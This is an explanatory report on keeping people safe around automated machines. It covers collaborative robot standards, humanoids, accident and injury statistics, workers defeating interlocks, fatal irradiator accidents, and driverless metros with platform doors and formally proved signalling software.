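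Hand guiding puts the robot under a worker's direct control. OSHA gives the example of a worker who steers a robot as it picks up a heavy box and places it on a truck. The robot carries the weight but moves only while the worker holds down a control. This assumes that the worker can see what the robot is about to hit, including other people, and will let go in time. Hand guiding hardly reduces the payload, but the robot works at human pace and occupies a worker for that part of the job.

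Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but limits how hard it does so. Safety then depends on keeping every contact within what that part of the body can take, instead of on keeping people out. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set limits on force and pressure for each body region. OSHA, which refers to the US version, says the limits are meant to avoid pain and that designers must prevent any contact with the face, temples and throat. The limits also depend on whether the body part can move away from the robot or is trapped against something, such as a table.

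A simple model shows why this costs speed and payload. Treat the body part as a spring of stiffness k that cannot move away, and let an arm with moving mass m hit it at speed v. If the spring absorbs all the arm's energy, the peak force is

F = v√(km),

so the highest permissible speed is the force limit divided by √(km). Making the moving mass four times greater halves that speed. The model ignores the push of the motors, which makes a trapped hand worse off. OSHA confirms that such robots usually run at much lower speeds and payloads than they are capable of.

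The method also limits which tools the robot can use, because pressure is force divided by area, and a sharp edge concentrates force on a small area. Designers round the edges of grippers, pad the corners and add springs, but they cannot do this to a knife that has to cut. The castings in the first example may also have sharp edges, which would rule out the method whatever the tool.

The fence and the separation formula both support the claim that a moving robot touches nobody, while force limiting supports only the claim that its touch injures nobody. In requirements engineering terms, force limiting weakens the requirement as well as changing the domain knowledge. Many cells combine the methods, so the robot runs fast when nobody is nearby and, when somebody comes close, slows to a speed at which contact would be harmless.

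### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 changed

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 did not cover collaborative work in detail, and ISO/TS 15066 added that detail five years later. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the new edition incorporates that specification, along with guidance on grippers and on loading parts by hand. Nelson Shea expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a separate standard eventually.

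The new edition also replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, read this as meaning that the robot alone does not determine safety. I think the change is right, since buyers could easily take "collaborative" on a label to mean that an arm was safe for any job. OSHA warns that even a robot with a payload of 3 kg can be part of a very dangerous application. It also wants separate risk assessments for two identical machines in the same plant, because one may stand beside a wall and the other beside a walkway.

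The 2011 edition required the same reliability from the safety controls of every robot. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition relaxes this requirement for small robots by creating a Class I, for arms with a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 mm per second. Their safety controls need to reach only performance level b, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. All other robots still need level d, which allows fewer than one per million hours.

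Software now provides more of the protection that steel barriers used to provide. Nelson Shea counts more than 20 required safety functions for the robot, compared with a few in 2011. They include limits on speed and stopping distance, and a monitored standstill, in which the motors keep their power but any movement triggers a stop. A software boundary is easier to fit to a task than a fence, but easier to move without anyone noticing. The new edition therefore requires manufacturers to assess cyber threats, and OSHA suggests comparing checksums, short codes computed from the safety settings, to check whether anyone has changed the settings since the last inspection.

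Nelson Shea expected the 2011 edition to lapse in the spring of 2027. Part 2 of the new edition (ISO, 2025), which covers applications and cells, excludes places that the public can enter and the hazards that arise when a robot arm moves around on a mobile platform.

### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

ISO 10218 may cover a humanoid robot's arms, but it does not cover its walking. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional body, notes that most robot standards assume a machine is fixed in place or stable when standing still.

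A fenced cell relies on the machine being safe when stopped, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. A gate switch that cuts the power could drop the robot on the person who opened the gate. A fence still works if it is far enough away for the robot to fall over inside it and strong enough to stop a robot that walks into it. Without a fence, the designer has to allow for the robot's height as well as its reach, or show that the robot can always sit down under control before its power fails.

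Barriers still appear to be the norm for humanoid robots in 2026, although no public register seems to record how many work behind them. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months and reports large advance orders for machines that would work beside people. He adds that the safety standards for this are far from ready. For now, according to *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, companies that use two-legged robots bear the risk of injury and damage from falls themselves.

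Agility Robotics designed Digit 5 to work without a cage and plans to ship it in 2027. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes two layers of protection. The robot detects people and adjusts its motion, and equipment from FORT Robotics adds sensing outside the robot and a handheld device that lets a supervisor stop it. The outside sensing will not necessarily fail when the robot's vision does. But the handheld device is a much weaker safeguard than a gate switch, because the supervisor has to notice the danger first and cannot watch a whole fleet.

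Some in the industry rely more on learning from experience. Erikk Cass of iMerit, whom Koetsier cites, argues that robots need to learn continuously from every failure and unexpected situation. He puts humanoids about ten years behind self-driving cars in the data systems this requires. iMerit sells data services, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Learning from failures should make accidents rarer, but in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, who heads that humanoid maker, distinguishes between a machine that is clever on average and one that is safe in the worst case. His company works on touch sensing across the robot's whole body, which would bring a humanoid closer to the force-limited arm.

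The missing standard is ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. In its proposal for the project, ISO said that such machines were already in use and that none of its standards for industrial robots, driverless trucks and service robots covered them. By June 2026 the text was a committee draft, which national bodies review before a wider vote. Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to the middle of 2028. The standard will cover only the robot. Questions about people, tools and floor layout belong in a separate Part 2 on applications, which ISO plans to write. If Digit 5 ships on schedule, its first customers will have to make their own case that it can work safely without a fence.

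## Why do people still get hurt by guarded machines?

Guarded machines still injure people mainly because people go inside the guards, usually to clear a jam, adjust something or make a repair. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths by searching a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot". Stationary robots were involved in 83 percent of the deaths, and in 78 percent the robot hit the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the 41 people died during robot maintenance. The records describe the work in 17 of those cases, and 12 of them involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

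Layne treats these figures as lower bounds, since many of the older records are just a few lines long. Only ten of the 41 records mention a cell, cage or light curtain, so the records cannot show how many of the robots had guards or how often someone had bypassed one.

Nonfatal injuries follow a similar pattern. Sanders, Sener and Chen found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA. Stationary robots caused 54 of these, mainly amputating fingers and fracturing heads and torsos. Mobile robots caused the other 23 and mostly broke legs and feet. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) concludes that guards and collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual extremities, such as hands and feet. The reports come only from states where federal OSHA enforces the rules, so they leave out Michigan, which tied with Ohio for the most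 deaths in Layne's count.

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest set of cases, with 1,076 claims, most of them for minor injuries. It was unclear from more than half of the descriptions whether the robot had a cage. Of the remaining claims, 150 involved a caged robot and 336 an uncaged one. About a fifth of all the claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, which a fence would not prevent.

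### What the counts leave out

None of these counts includes the hours people spent near robots, which are needed to calculate risk. By Layne's figures, an hour of maintenance would be about 27 times as deadly as any other hour if maintenance took up 5 percent of those hours, but only 1.4 times as deadly if it took up half. Likewise, stationary robots may account for most of the deaths simply because most industrial robots are stationary.

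Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Layne found 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, so the risk per robot has probably fallen. In Ohio, claims fell by 51 percent over 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped, but their data cannot separate that effect from a drop in factory employment.

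The counts also omit every accident that a guard prevented. If a fence stopped everyone except people who deliberately went in, every death at that site would follow an entry, however many lives the fence had saved. A high share of deaths from entry therefore suggests that much of the remaining risk comes from people going inside the fence, not that fences should be removed.

### A death in Michigan

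On July 21, 1984, a robot killed an experienced operator at a die-casting plant in Michigan. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) describe the layout in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*. Once a minute, the robot took a casting from one machine, dipped it in a tank and put it into a press. Two horizontal rails with an interlocked gate separated it from the workers, but the barrier left a gap of 32 inches at one end and 19 inches at the other.

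The operator was 34, had 15 years' experience and had finished a week's training on the robot earlier that month. He climbed through the rails or walked through a gap while the robot was running. Nobody knows why he went in, but he had an air hose with him and may have been cleaning scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel pole. The robot stalled but kept pushing. A worker at the next machine found him after hearing the hose hiss for 10 or 15 minutes, and the operator died five days later.

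The company had installed the safety pole to stop the arm if it moved erratically. Without the pole, the robot would have had nothing to crush him against at that spot. Neither he nor the managers had recognised the danger.

CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) concludes that the rail was probably less effective against deliberate entry than against unintentional entry. A rail stops a person who stumbles or isn't paying attention, but anybody who wants to get past can do so in seconds. There was also a 32-inch gap, about as wide as a doorway, and the gate's interlock could not detect anyone who used it. Sanderson and colleagues therefore overemphasize the operator's own behaviour when they suggest it may have been the major factor because his trainers had forbidden entry and coworkers had warned him about it. The company later put up a chain-link fence that closed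 the gaps.

Sanderson and colleagues compared the case with four deaths in Japan. All five victims knew the robots well and went in to fix something themselves, and in each case the robot struck from behind and crushed the person against other equipment. Five cases are very few, and the investigators chose them because they were fatal. Surveys of non-fatal injuries from the same period give a different impression. CDC reports that unauthorised entry accounted for 11.2 percent of robot injuries in Japan and 5.1 percent in Sweden, and that the largest share in both countries happened during programming or repair. Most of those people presumably had permission to be there, and a better fence would not have helped them because their work was inside it.

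### How often do workers defeat safeguards?

People defeat a safeguard when they deliberately disable or bypass it. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, asked 940 people, mostly safety experts, how common this was in German metalworking. On average, they estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14 percent of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23 percent. These figures are impressions, not counts, but inspectors also examined 202 actual cases.

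Safeguards were easy to defeat, according to the full report from the German accident insurers, now called DGUV. Defeating one took 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of cases needed no special tool or key. In 19 cases the manufacturer's own technicians had shown the workers how. Workers who had defeated a safeguard for one task did not restore it for automatic operation more than two thirds of the time. Fifty-eight percent of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so old machinery does not explain the problem.

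The reasons for defeating safeguards were mostly practical. In the larger survey, 43 percent of the explanations concerned time or output. Operators also said that guards blocked their view of the tool or the workpiece. On 30 to 40 percent of the machines where workers had defeated a safeguard for automatic running or for setting up, they had no safe way to do that work with the safeguard in place.

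Operators also rated the danger lower than inspectors did, at 2.5 on a six-point scale compared with 4.2. The researchers put this down to experience, because a shortcut that has gone well a thousand times feels safe. Suppose a machine jams eight times a shift, and clearing each jam takes five minutes with a full shutdown or 30 seconds without one. The shortcut saves 36 minutes a shift. If it carries a one-in-a-million chance of injury each time, a worker who takes it 2,000 times a year has a 1-in-500 annual chance of injury and would probably get through a 40-year career unhurt. An employer with 1,000 such workers should expect two injuries a year. The employer's records are therefore a better guide to the risk than a worker's own experience.

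DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey, conducted from 2020 to 2022 across all industries. On average, the 839 respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2 percent of machines, and permanently on 10 percent. Respondents said this was most common when clearing faults, named by 63 percent, followed by setting up and repair, each named by just over half. Most believed that defeating safeguards had become less common over ten years.

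The two surveys cannot confirm that belief, because the first counted defeated devices and the second counted machines with defeated safeguards. The 2006 figure was 37 percent of devices, and the later figure was 39.6 percent of machines in wood and metal processing. A machine with several safeguards counts as soon as somebody has defeated one, so the later figure could reflect a lower rate per device. For example, if each machine had three safeguards, and workers defeated each independently 15 percent of the time, 39 percent of machines would have at least one defeated safeguard.

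Half of the respondents said that a superior had known of a case in which a safeguard was defeated at their company. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33 percent of machines were affected, compared with 22.9 percent elsewhere. They were also twice as likely to report that it had caused an accident. Small firms tolerated it more and may differ in other ways, so tolerance may not explain the whole difference.

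An engineer whose safety proof relies on an interlock might assume that workers defeat it once in 100,000 hours, and only briefly each time. If the German figures are even roughly right, the assumption that the safeguards work is false all the time on about one machine in ten.

### Entering a room with a lethal source

Even great danger may not be enough to make people respect an interlock, as experience with industrial irradiators suggests. These plants sterilise medical supplies with intense radiation in a room with thick concrete walls. At many of them the source is radioactive cobalt, which a hoist lowers into a deep pool of water when anyone needs to enter the room.

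*The Radiological Accident in Soreq*, a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes an operator's death in Israel in 1990. Cartons jammed on the conveyor and stopped the cobalt source from descending fully into its pool. A badly adjusted switch signalled that the source was safely in the pool, but a radiation monitor inside sounded an alarm. The operator trusted the switch because its "source down" signal had never been wrong, while the monitor had given a false alarm about three years earlier.

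The door should still have stayed locked, since it opened only after a successful test of the monitor. The operator unplugged the monitor, then turned a power key on and off while pressing the test button, which produced electrical pulses that the circuit accepted as normal background radiation. Staff had known this trick for some time and used it when the test failed to release the lock, as it occasionally did, but managers didn't know about it. The operator went in without checking his portable meter, which had a broken connection. He worked for a minute or two before he felt his eyes burning, and he died 36 days later.

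His reasoning about the two signals was understandable if he was only asking which one was more often wrong. But believing a false alarm would have meant some lost production and a phone call to his supervisor, whereas disbelieving a true one was fatal. Even a 1 percent chance that the alarm was genuine should have kept him out. The plant's rules also required this, though the written version was in English and most of the operators knew little English.

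In San Salvador in 1989, a source also stuck in the exposed position. According to IAEA's *Industrial Irradiators*, the operator bypassed safety systems that were already in poor condition and took two other workers in with him to free it. One of the three died and another lost a leg. A knife could unlock the plant's door. IAEA's *The Radiological Accident at the Irradiation Facility in Nesvizh* (1996) describes a third such case, in Belarus in 1991, where an operator bypassed several safety features to clear a jam and received a fatal dose.

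The IAEA lists two earlier deaths at irradiators, in Italy in 1975 and Norway in 1982. Five fatal accidents in about 16 years is few for several hundred plants, and the interlocks must have prevented others. Still, at least three of the five began when something got stuck.

### Removing the reason to go in

Regulators have long asked for interlocks that are harder to defeat, but workers went on defeating them easily, as the 2006 figures show. A European standard, EN 1088, required that nobody should be able to defeat an interlock "in a simple manner", meaning by hand or with a readily available object such as a screw, a coin or a key.

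ISO 14119, the international standard that replaced it, also requires designers to look for motives to defeat the guard. For each task, such as setting up or finding a fault, they ask whether disabling the guard would make the work quicker or easier, or is the only way to do it. If so, they should change the machine, for instance by adding a mode in which a worker can watch the tool move slowly. Where a motive remains, designers add obstacles, such as hiding the switch or coding it so that a spare part from another gate won't operate it. The controller can also check whether its signals are plausible. If a machine has jammed and restarted six times but the switch has never signalled an open gate, somebody has probably defeated it.

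A safeguard can give people a reason to defeat it. Tomei (2012), in *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, recalls at least two machines that protective devices had made unusable. Sanderson and colleagues reported in 1986 that some European countries were using fewer guards, to avoid a false sense of security and encourage self-discipline. The German evidence supports the narrower change of using guards that get in the way less. In the later survey, 45 percent of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as gates, but only 15 percent said the same of light barriers and similar devices.

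The usual procedure for people who must go in is lockout. A worker turns off the machine's energy supply, fastens the switch with a personal padlock, and keeps the key until the job is finished. This prevents anyone else from restarting the machine by mistake. One of the Japanese victims died in such a restart. Lockout also prevents automatic restarts. In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe a driverless forklift that had stopped because of an obstruction. A warehouse worker apparently pulled a piece of plastic off its forks without pressing the emergency stop. With the obstruction gone, the forklift resumed work and its forks came down on him.

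Lockout takes time, and workers can't use it while diagnosing faults that show up only when the machine has power. It also protects people only from hazards that end when the power is cut. At Soreq, a colleague had switched the power off before the operator arrived, which silenced the alarm, but the cobalt was still emitting radiation.

Trapped keys depend less on memory and discipline. One key both runs the machine and opens the door. It comes out of the control panel only when the machine is off, and out of the door only when the door is locked, so the machine cannot run while the door is open. But the designer has to tie the key to the right condition. The Soreq door key could be removed from the console only in the "off" position, but it could be removed there even if the source had not reached the pool.

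Later changes to a site can also break the link. *Entry into Co-60 radiography enclosure with source exposed*, from RELIR, a French collection of radiation incidents, describes a company that bought a source container that did not fit its trapped-key system. The company stopped using the system, and three years later a radiographer entered the enclosure while the source was exposed and received a fairly small dose. The company then adapted the system so that the enclosure opens only when the source is fully inside its container.

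The most reliable remedy is to leave people with less to do inside the fence. Designers can put control panels, grease points and adjustments outside, fit windows or cameras where workers need to see the process, provide a way to clear jams from outside, and prevent jams in the first place. In 1981, after several jams at other plants, the supplier of the Soreq irradiator recommended a steel shroud to keep cartons away from the source. The owners treated this as optional. They obtained drawings for the shroud in February 1990, four months before the accident, and planned to fit it later that year.

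## What do sealed tracks and platform doors achieve for driverless metros?

Sealed tracks and platform doors keep people and objects off the line, so a metro train can run safely with nobody watching the track ahead. Platform doors also prevent most falls and suicides at the stations that have them, whether or not the trains have drivers. Unlike factory staff, the people on a platform have had no safety training, and they include children and people who are drunk or suicidal.

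### Grades of automation

Railways grade automation (GoA) by how much the staff on a train still have to do.

| Grade | What people on the train do |
|---|---|
| GoA1 | A driver drives, and a protection system brakes if the train goes too fast |
| GoA2 | Software drives between stations, while a driver works the doors, starts the train and watches the track |
| GoA3 | There is no driver, but an attendant helps with doors and emergencies |
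| GoA4 | The train needs no staff on board |

GoA4 is unattended operation, but the big step for safety comes earlier, from GoA2 to GoA3, which removes the person looking out of the front window. Ireneus Suwalski of Siemens Mobility, interviewed for heise online's *Autonomous trains*, recalls someone in Berlin throwing a shopping cart onto the track from a bridge. A driverless long-distance train would have to detect such objects from far away while travelling at high speed, and he sees no really good solution yet. A metro can avoid much of the problem because its line is short enough to secure.

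According to the *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) by UITP, the international association of public transport, 64 fully automated lines were running in 42 cities at the end of 2018, with a total length of 1,026 km. UITP expected the length to triple by 2023. It slightly more than doubled, to 2,279 km in 60 cities, or 11 percent of the world's metro network, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* (2026), a study by the Paris-based operator RATP Dev, puts the total above 2,300 km, with about 1,000 km in China. It also cites a forecast that the total will double by 2030, which calls for caution because UITP's earlier forecast was too high.

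### How the parts fit together

Exclusive track carries only metro trains and has no level crossings. Tunnel walls, viaducts or fences keep people out between stations. Fraunhofer's *Safe and driverless public transport* describes a metro tunnel as closed infrastructure with manageable outside influences, and adds that metro lines usually run identical trains. The remaining dangers are mostly other trains and people at stations.

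Automatic train protection prevents collisions between trains by calculating how fast a train may go at each point and applying the emergency brake if the train exceeds that speed. The calculation depends on how far ahead the line is clear. Older signalling divides the track into fixed sections and keeps a following train out of any occupied section. In communications-based train control (CBTC), trains continually report their positions, usually by radio, and a trackside computer sends each one a limit on how far it may go. The limit can move forward with the train in front, which lets trains run closer together.

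A train moving at speed v, with a reaction time t and a guaranteed braking rate a, needs a clear distance of at least

d = vt + v²/(2a) + m,

where m is a margin for errors in position. At 80 km/h, with a reaction time of two seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the distance is about 290 metres plus the margin.

Platform doors separate passengers from the track. They open only when a train has stopped behind them, and the train may leave only when they have closed and locked, just as a robot may be allowed to move only when its gate is locked. The train also has to stop precisely enough for its doors to line up with those on the platform.

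Schwarz (2005), in *Aus SMARAGT wird RUBIN*, describes how trains in Nuremberg stop at stations and depart. The trains exchange data with the track through cable loops. A train recognises the station from its own position, stops to the centimetre, blocks itself from departing and releases its doors. It can leave once the doors have shut. The system has three trackside computers, so if one fails, the other two can still check each other's results.

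### What the proof for Paris line 14 covers

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in October 1998 as a driverless line with full-height platform doors. Its builders wrote the safety-critical software with the B method, in which programmers describe a program using sets and logic, prove properties of the description, and turn it into code through steps they also prove correct. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that the software took more than 110,000 lines of B, which were translated into 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada.

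A B model has variables, operations that change them, and an invariant, which is a statement that must always be true. Suppose the track consists of numbered sections, and Z(t) is the set of sections that train t may enter. For any two different trains t and u, the invariant is

Z(t) ∩ Z(u) = ∅,

so no section ever belongs to two trains. One operation grants a new section s to train t, on the precondition that no other train holds s. The programmer must prove that if the invariant I and the precondition P hold beforehand, then I still holds after the operation S. In B's notation this proof obligation is

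I ∧ P ⇒ [S] I.

The proof is that Z(t) and Z(u) did not overlap before, and s was not in Z(u), so adding s to Z(t) cannot make them overlap. If the programmer forgets the precondition, the proof fails, which exposes the mistake before anyone runs the program. A successful proof covers any number of trains and any order of events, which no set of test runs could do.

The next stage is refinement. If the computer stores the set Z(t) as a row of ones and zeros, for example, the programmer proves that every change to the row matches the corresponding change to the set. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* describes this process at Siemens, where engineers prove each step until the model is concrete enough for a tool to generate Ada code from it.

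*Applying a Formal Method in Industry* reports 23,000 proof obligations for train-protection software. A tool proved 83 percent automatically, which left nearly 4,000 for people to work through with its help. The engineers also added 3,000 mathematical rules to make the proofs easier. A false rule could let the tool "prove" something untrue, so the rules needed proofs too, and people did about 450 of those by hand.

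According to the same paper, nobody found a bug in line 14's software after the proof was complete, either during validation, on-site testing or more than 20 years of service. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) says the software is still in use on the extended line. CLEARSY sells the proof tool, so it has an incentive to advertise this record, but a serious software fault on a busy Paris metro line would have been hard to hide.

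The proof assumes that the program receives correct numbers for positions, speeds and door states, that the hardware executes the code correctly, and that the brakes achieve their guaranteed rate. If slippery rails reduced braking from 1 to 0.7 metres per second squared, the train in the example above would need almost 400 metres to stop, but a correctly proved program would still allow it only about 290 metres plus the margin. In the K, S, R formula, the B proof shows that the code meets the specification S, while the brakes, sensors and doors belong to the domain knowledge K.

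The proof hardly covers passengers, because the train-protection software can keep two trains from occupying the same section of track but can't stop anyone from stepping off a platform. The doors have to keep passengers off the track, and the evidence that they do comes from sensors, inspections and accident records rather than a logical proof.

This division of labour lets railways use the same kind of proof on lines in very different surroundings. According to Leuschel's *Programming in B* (2024), Siemens has adapted line 14's product for many other metros, including Paris line 4, and Alstom uses B to generate code for a control system on around 100 lines. Proved software can be reused in other cities, although platform doors still have to be built at every station. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that the European standard for railway software recommends formal methods for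 the most critical functions, and that one project estimated their benefits at about five times their cost.

### How well do platform doors work?

Platform doors differ mainly in height. Full-height doors close off the track completely, while half-height gates are cheaper and let air through but leave a gap above. The best evidence on both comes from studies of suicide, because metro suicides are common enough to count and operators record them.

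Law, Yip and colleagues compared deaths before and after Hong Kong's railway fitted doors to part of its network (*Evaluating the effectiveness of barrier installation for preventing railway suicides*, 2009). Chung, Kang and colleagues used monthly records from 121 stations in Seoul (*The effectiveness of platform screen doors for the prevention of subway suicides*, 2016), and Xing and colleagues did the same for 94 stations in Shanghai (*Evaluating the effectiveness of platform screen doors for preventing metro suicides*, 2019). Ueda, Sawada and Matsubayashi (2015) studied half-height doors on one company's lines in Tokyo. Their results appear in *Platform gates and doors*, a guide from the FRA, the US railway safety regulator.

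| City | Period | Fall in suicides | Did suicides move to other stations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 1997–2007 | 59.9% | No significant sign |
| Tokyo | 2004–2014 | 76% | Not fully examined |
| Seoul | 2003–2012 | 89% | Not examined for other operators |
| Shanghai | 2008–2017 | 90.9% | No significant sign |

All four studies used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of rare events. In its simplest form, the expected number of suicides λ at a station follows

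log λ = a + bD + other terms,

where D is 0 before the station has doors and 1 afterwards. The doors then multiply the expected number by e^b. The 89 percent fall in Seoul corresponds to b of about −2.2. Because suicides at any one station are rare, the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 57 to 97 percent in Seoul and from 33 to 93 percent in Tokyo.

Taller doors prevented more suicides. Neither Seoul nor Shanghai recorded a suicide at a station with full-height doors. In Shanghai, doors 1.5 metres high reduced suicides by 79.2 percent and doors 1.2 metres high by 60.2 percent. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* (Belur, Sherry and colleagues, 2024) reports that seven people died by suicide at Tokyo stations after half-height doors were installed, five of whom had climbed over them. No one fell accidentally at the Tokyo stations with doors. Half-height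 doors therefore largely secure the assumption that nobody falls onto the track, but not that nobody goes there deliberately. The rail around the Michigan robot did not prevent deliberate entry either.

It is harder to establish whether people died elsewhere instead. Hong Kong had 76 railway suicides in 11 years, or about seven a year, so a statistical test could easily have missed one or two extra deaths a year at unsealed platforms. Displacement seems possible where a barrier covers only one station. Belur and colleagues describe a one-metre fence between the tracks at one of seven Swedish stations, where suicides fell by 62.5 percent while those at the comparison stations rose by 162 percent, but they consider the question unresolved. The evidence that barriers keep people away from trains is strong, but none of the four studies in the table established whether people turned to other methods,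 so the reductions in suicides are not a count of lives saved.

City figures from Seoul also suggest that platform doors prevent deaths. According to The Asia Business Daily's *20 Years of Seoul Subway Platform Screen Doors Installation*, subway deaths averaged 37.1 a year before the city finished installing the doors in 2009 and 0.4 a year afterwards. The comparison has no control group, but few other changes to a metro could plausibly have eliminated almost all of its deaths.

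### Nuremberg detects people instead

Nuremberg runs driverless trains at platforms without doors. Its U3 line opened in June 2008 and shared some of its track with the U2, which still had drivers. According to Railway Technology, the platforms have no doors because installing them would have disrupted service and because drivers could not reliably stop U2 trains in line with the openings.

Nuremberg's planners had a detection system developed specially for the platform tracks, according to PB Consult's *Unattended Automated Metro Nuremberg*. Radar and cameras monitor the track, and if somebody enters it, the system triggers emergency braking and alerts the control centre, where staff can view the camera images. Other sensors raise an alarm when somebody walks into the tunnel.

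A detection system replaces the assumption that nobody is on the track with the assumption that it will detect anyone there in time for the train to stop. Better sensors can improve detection but do little to shorten the braking distance. With the braking rate assumed earlier and a reaction time of one second, a train entering a station at 50 km/h needs about 110 metres to stop. It cannot stop before reaching someone who falls 50 metres ahead, even if the radar reacts instantly. In October 2016, a man fell onto the track at Nuremberg's main station as a train was arriving. The safety system applied the emergency brake, but the train still ran over him.

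Such a system also has to work often. Community of Metros' *Enhancing Platform Safety without Platform Doors* reports that metros in an international benchmarking group average one intrusion onto the track per million passenger journeys, and that 65 percent of intrusions are intentional. Nuremberg's two driverless lines carry more than 200,000 people on an average workday, according to Fraunhofer, so at the group's average rate they would have an intrusion about every five days. Los Angeles tested a detection system at one station for six months, and the US transit regulator judged it capable of raising the alarm, apart from a few missed detections (FTA, 2021). On a line with drivers, the driver may notice an intrusion that the sensors miss.

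Cameras can also help before anyone reaches the track. *Reduction in suicides and suicide attempts following implementation of AI-based video surveillance* reports that both fell on the Stockholm metro, but it describes platform doors as the measure with the strongest evidence of preventing suicides at stations.

Nuremberg's choice made sense for a line that had to carry both kinds of train. Müller (2009), in *U3 success helps automatisation for the second time around*, reports that the U3 made 67,750 trips in its first six and a half months and achieved 99 percent availability. As managing director of the operating company, Müller had an interest in the line's success, but he admits that two types of operation are much harder to handle than one. Schwarz puts the planned cost of automation at €110 million, including the conversion of the U2, out of €610 million for the whole U3 project.

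### The cost of adding doors to an old line

Platform doors are easiest to fit when engineers can design the platforms, trains and signals together, but Paris has also converted old lines. Line 1, which opened in 1900, became fully driverless in 2012 after the operator fitted half-height doors and replaced the trains. The line stayed open for most of the work, which cost around €600 million. Line 4 followed about a decade later, for a little under €500 million.

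New York's subway is a harder case. A 2020 feasibility study for its operator, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), found that only 128 of the 472 stations could have platform doors, at a cost of about $7 billion, or $55 million per station. Many platforms are too narrow, have columns close to the edge or could not bear the weight. Some also serve trains with doors in different places. The study became public in 2022, soon after a man pushed Michelle Go to her death in front of a train at Times Square. The MTA then announced a trial of doors at three stations. It has since focused on fixed metal barriers along the platform edge, with a target of more than 100 stations by the end of 2025. The barriers are much cheaper because they have no moving parts, but they leave gaps where the train doors stop.

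In an assessment leaked in 2020, Transport for London estimated that driverless trains across the Underground would cost about £7 billion and judged them poor value for money. Part of the Jubilee line already has platform doors, although its trains have drivers. *Suicide patterns on the London Underground railway system, 2000–2010* describes doors across the network as unlikely in the near future because of their cost, and reports that full-height doors in Seoul cost 120 to 150 percent more than half-height ones.

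Even where doors fit, whether they are good value can depend on what the calculation includes. The FRA guide summarises a second Hong Kong study, by Law and Yip (2011), which found that doors reduced railway injuries by 68.8 percent. When Law and Yip counted only health benefits, each year of healthy life gained cost US$77,900, just above their limit of $74,700 for good value. When they also counted lost fares and passengers' waiting time after accidents, the cost fell to $65,400, below the limit.

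### Accidents on closed lines

Sealing a line does not prevent faults on the train itself. In June 2019 a driverless train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line left its terminus in the wrong direction, ran about 25 metres and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen passengers. A broken wire had stopped the command to change direction from reaching the motors, so they kept their previous setting. The rest of the control system had registered the change and cleared the train to leave. The assumptions about the environment held, because the line had platform doors and nobody was on the track, but the assumption that the motors would turn in the commanded direction was false.

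Railways also have to run trains manually when the automatic system breaks down. In May 2021, an empty train on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line was under manual control after a fault. Its driver took it the wrong way, and in a tunnel it hit an automatic train carrying 213 people, injuring most or all of them. The control system could guarantee the automatic train a clear track only while it controlled every other train on that track. During the recovery, preventing a collision depended on the driver and the staff directing him, who probably had less practice with manual operation than the crews of an ordinary metro.

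Platform doors add a hazard, because a person can get caught between the doors and the train. The FRA guide calls this rare but potentially fatal, and cites a man who died that way in Shanghai in 2007. Another passenger died in the gap at Seoul's Gimpo Airport station in October 2016. Closed doors therefore do not prove that the track side is empty, and a line with a wide gap also needs sensors in the gap.

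The doors also need repairs, some of them from the track side, where the doors don't protect maintenance staff as they do passengers. On May 28, 2016, a train killed a 19-year-old employee of a subcontractor while he was repairing a platform door at Guui station in Seoul. He was working alone, although the rules required two people, and trains were still running. The Sungkyun Times' *Subway Accidents* attributes badly built doors to low budgets and criticises the lack of designated managers for them. Each time a poorly made door breaks down, another worker could have to repair it from the track side.

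## How far can a factory or laboratory be closed?

Engineers can close a factory almost completely when the product always has the same shape, as chip makers do with silicon wafers. Loose parts and frequent faults make this harder, so most "lights-out" factories still keep staff nearby. In automated laboratories, the software can also misread the results even when all the robots work as planned.

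### Clean air for the wafer

Chip makers close their plants mainly to protect the product. They build circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. If defects land at random with an average density of D per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A that escape them is

e^(−AD).
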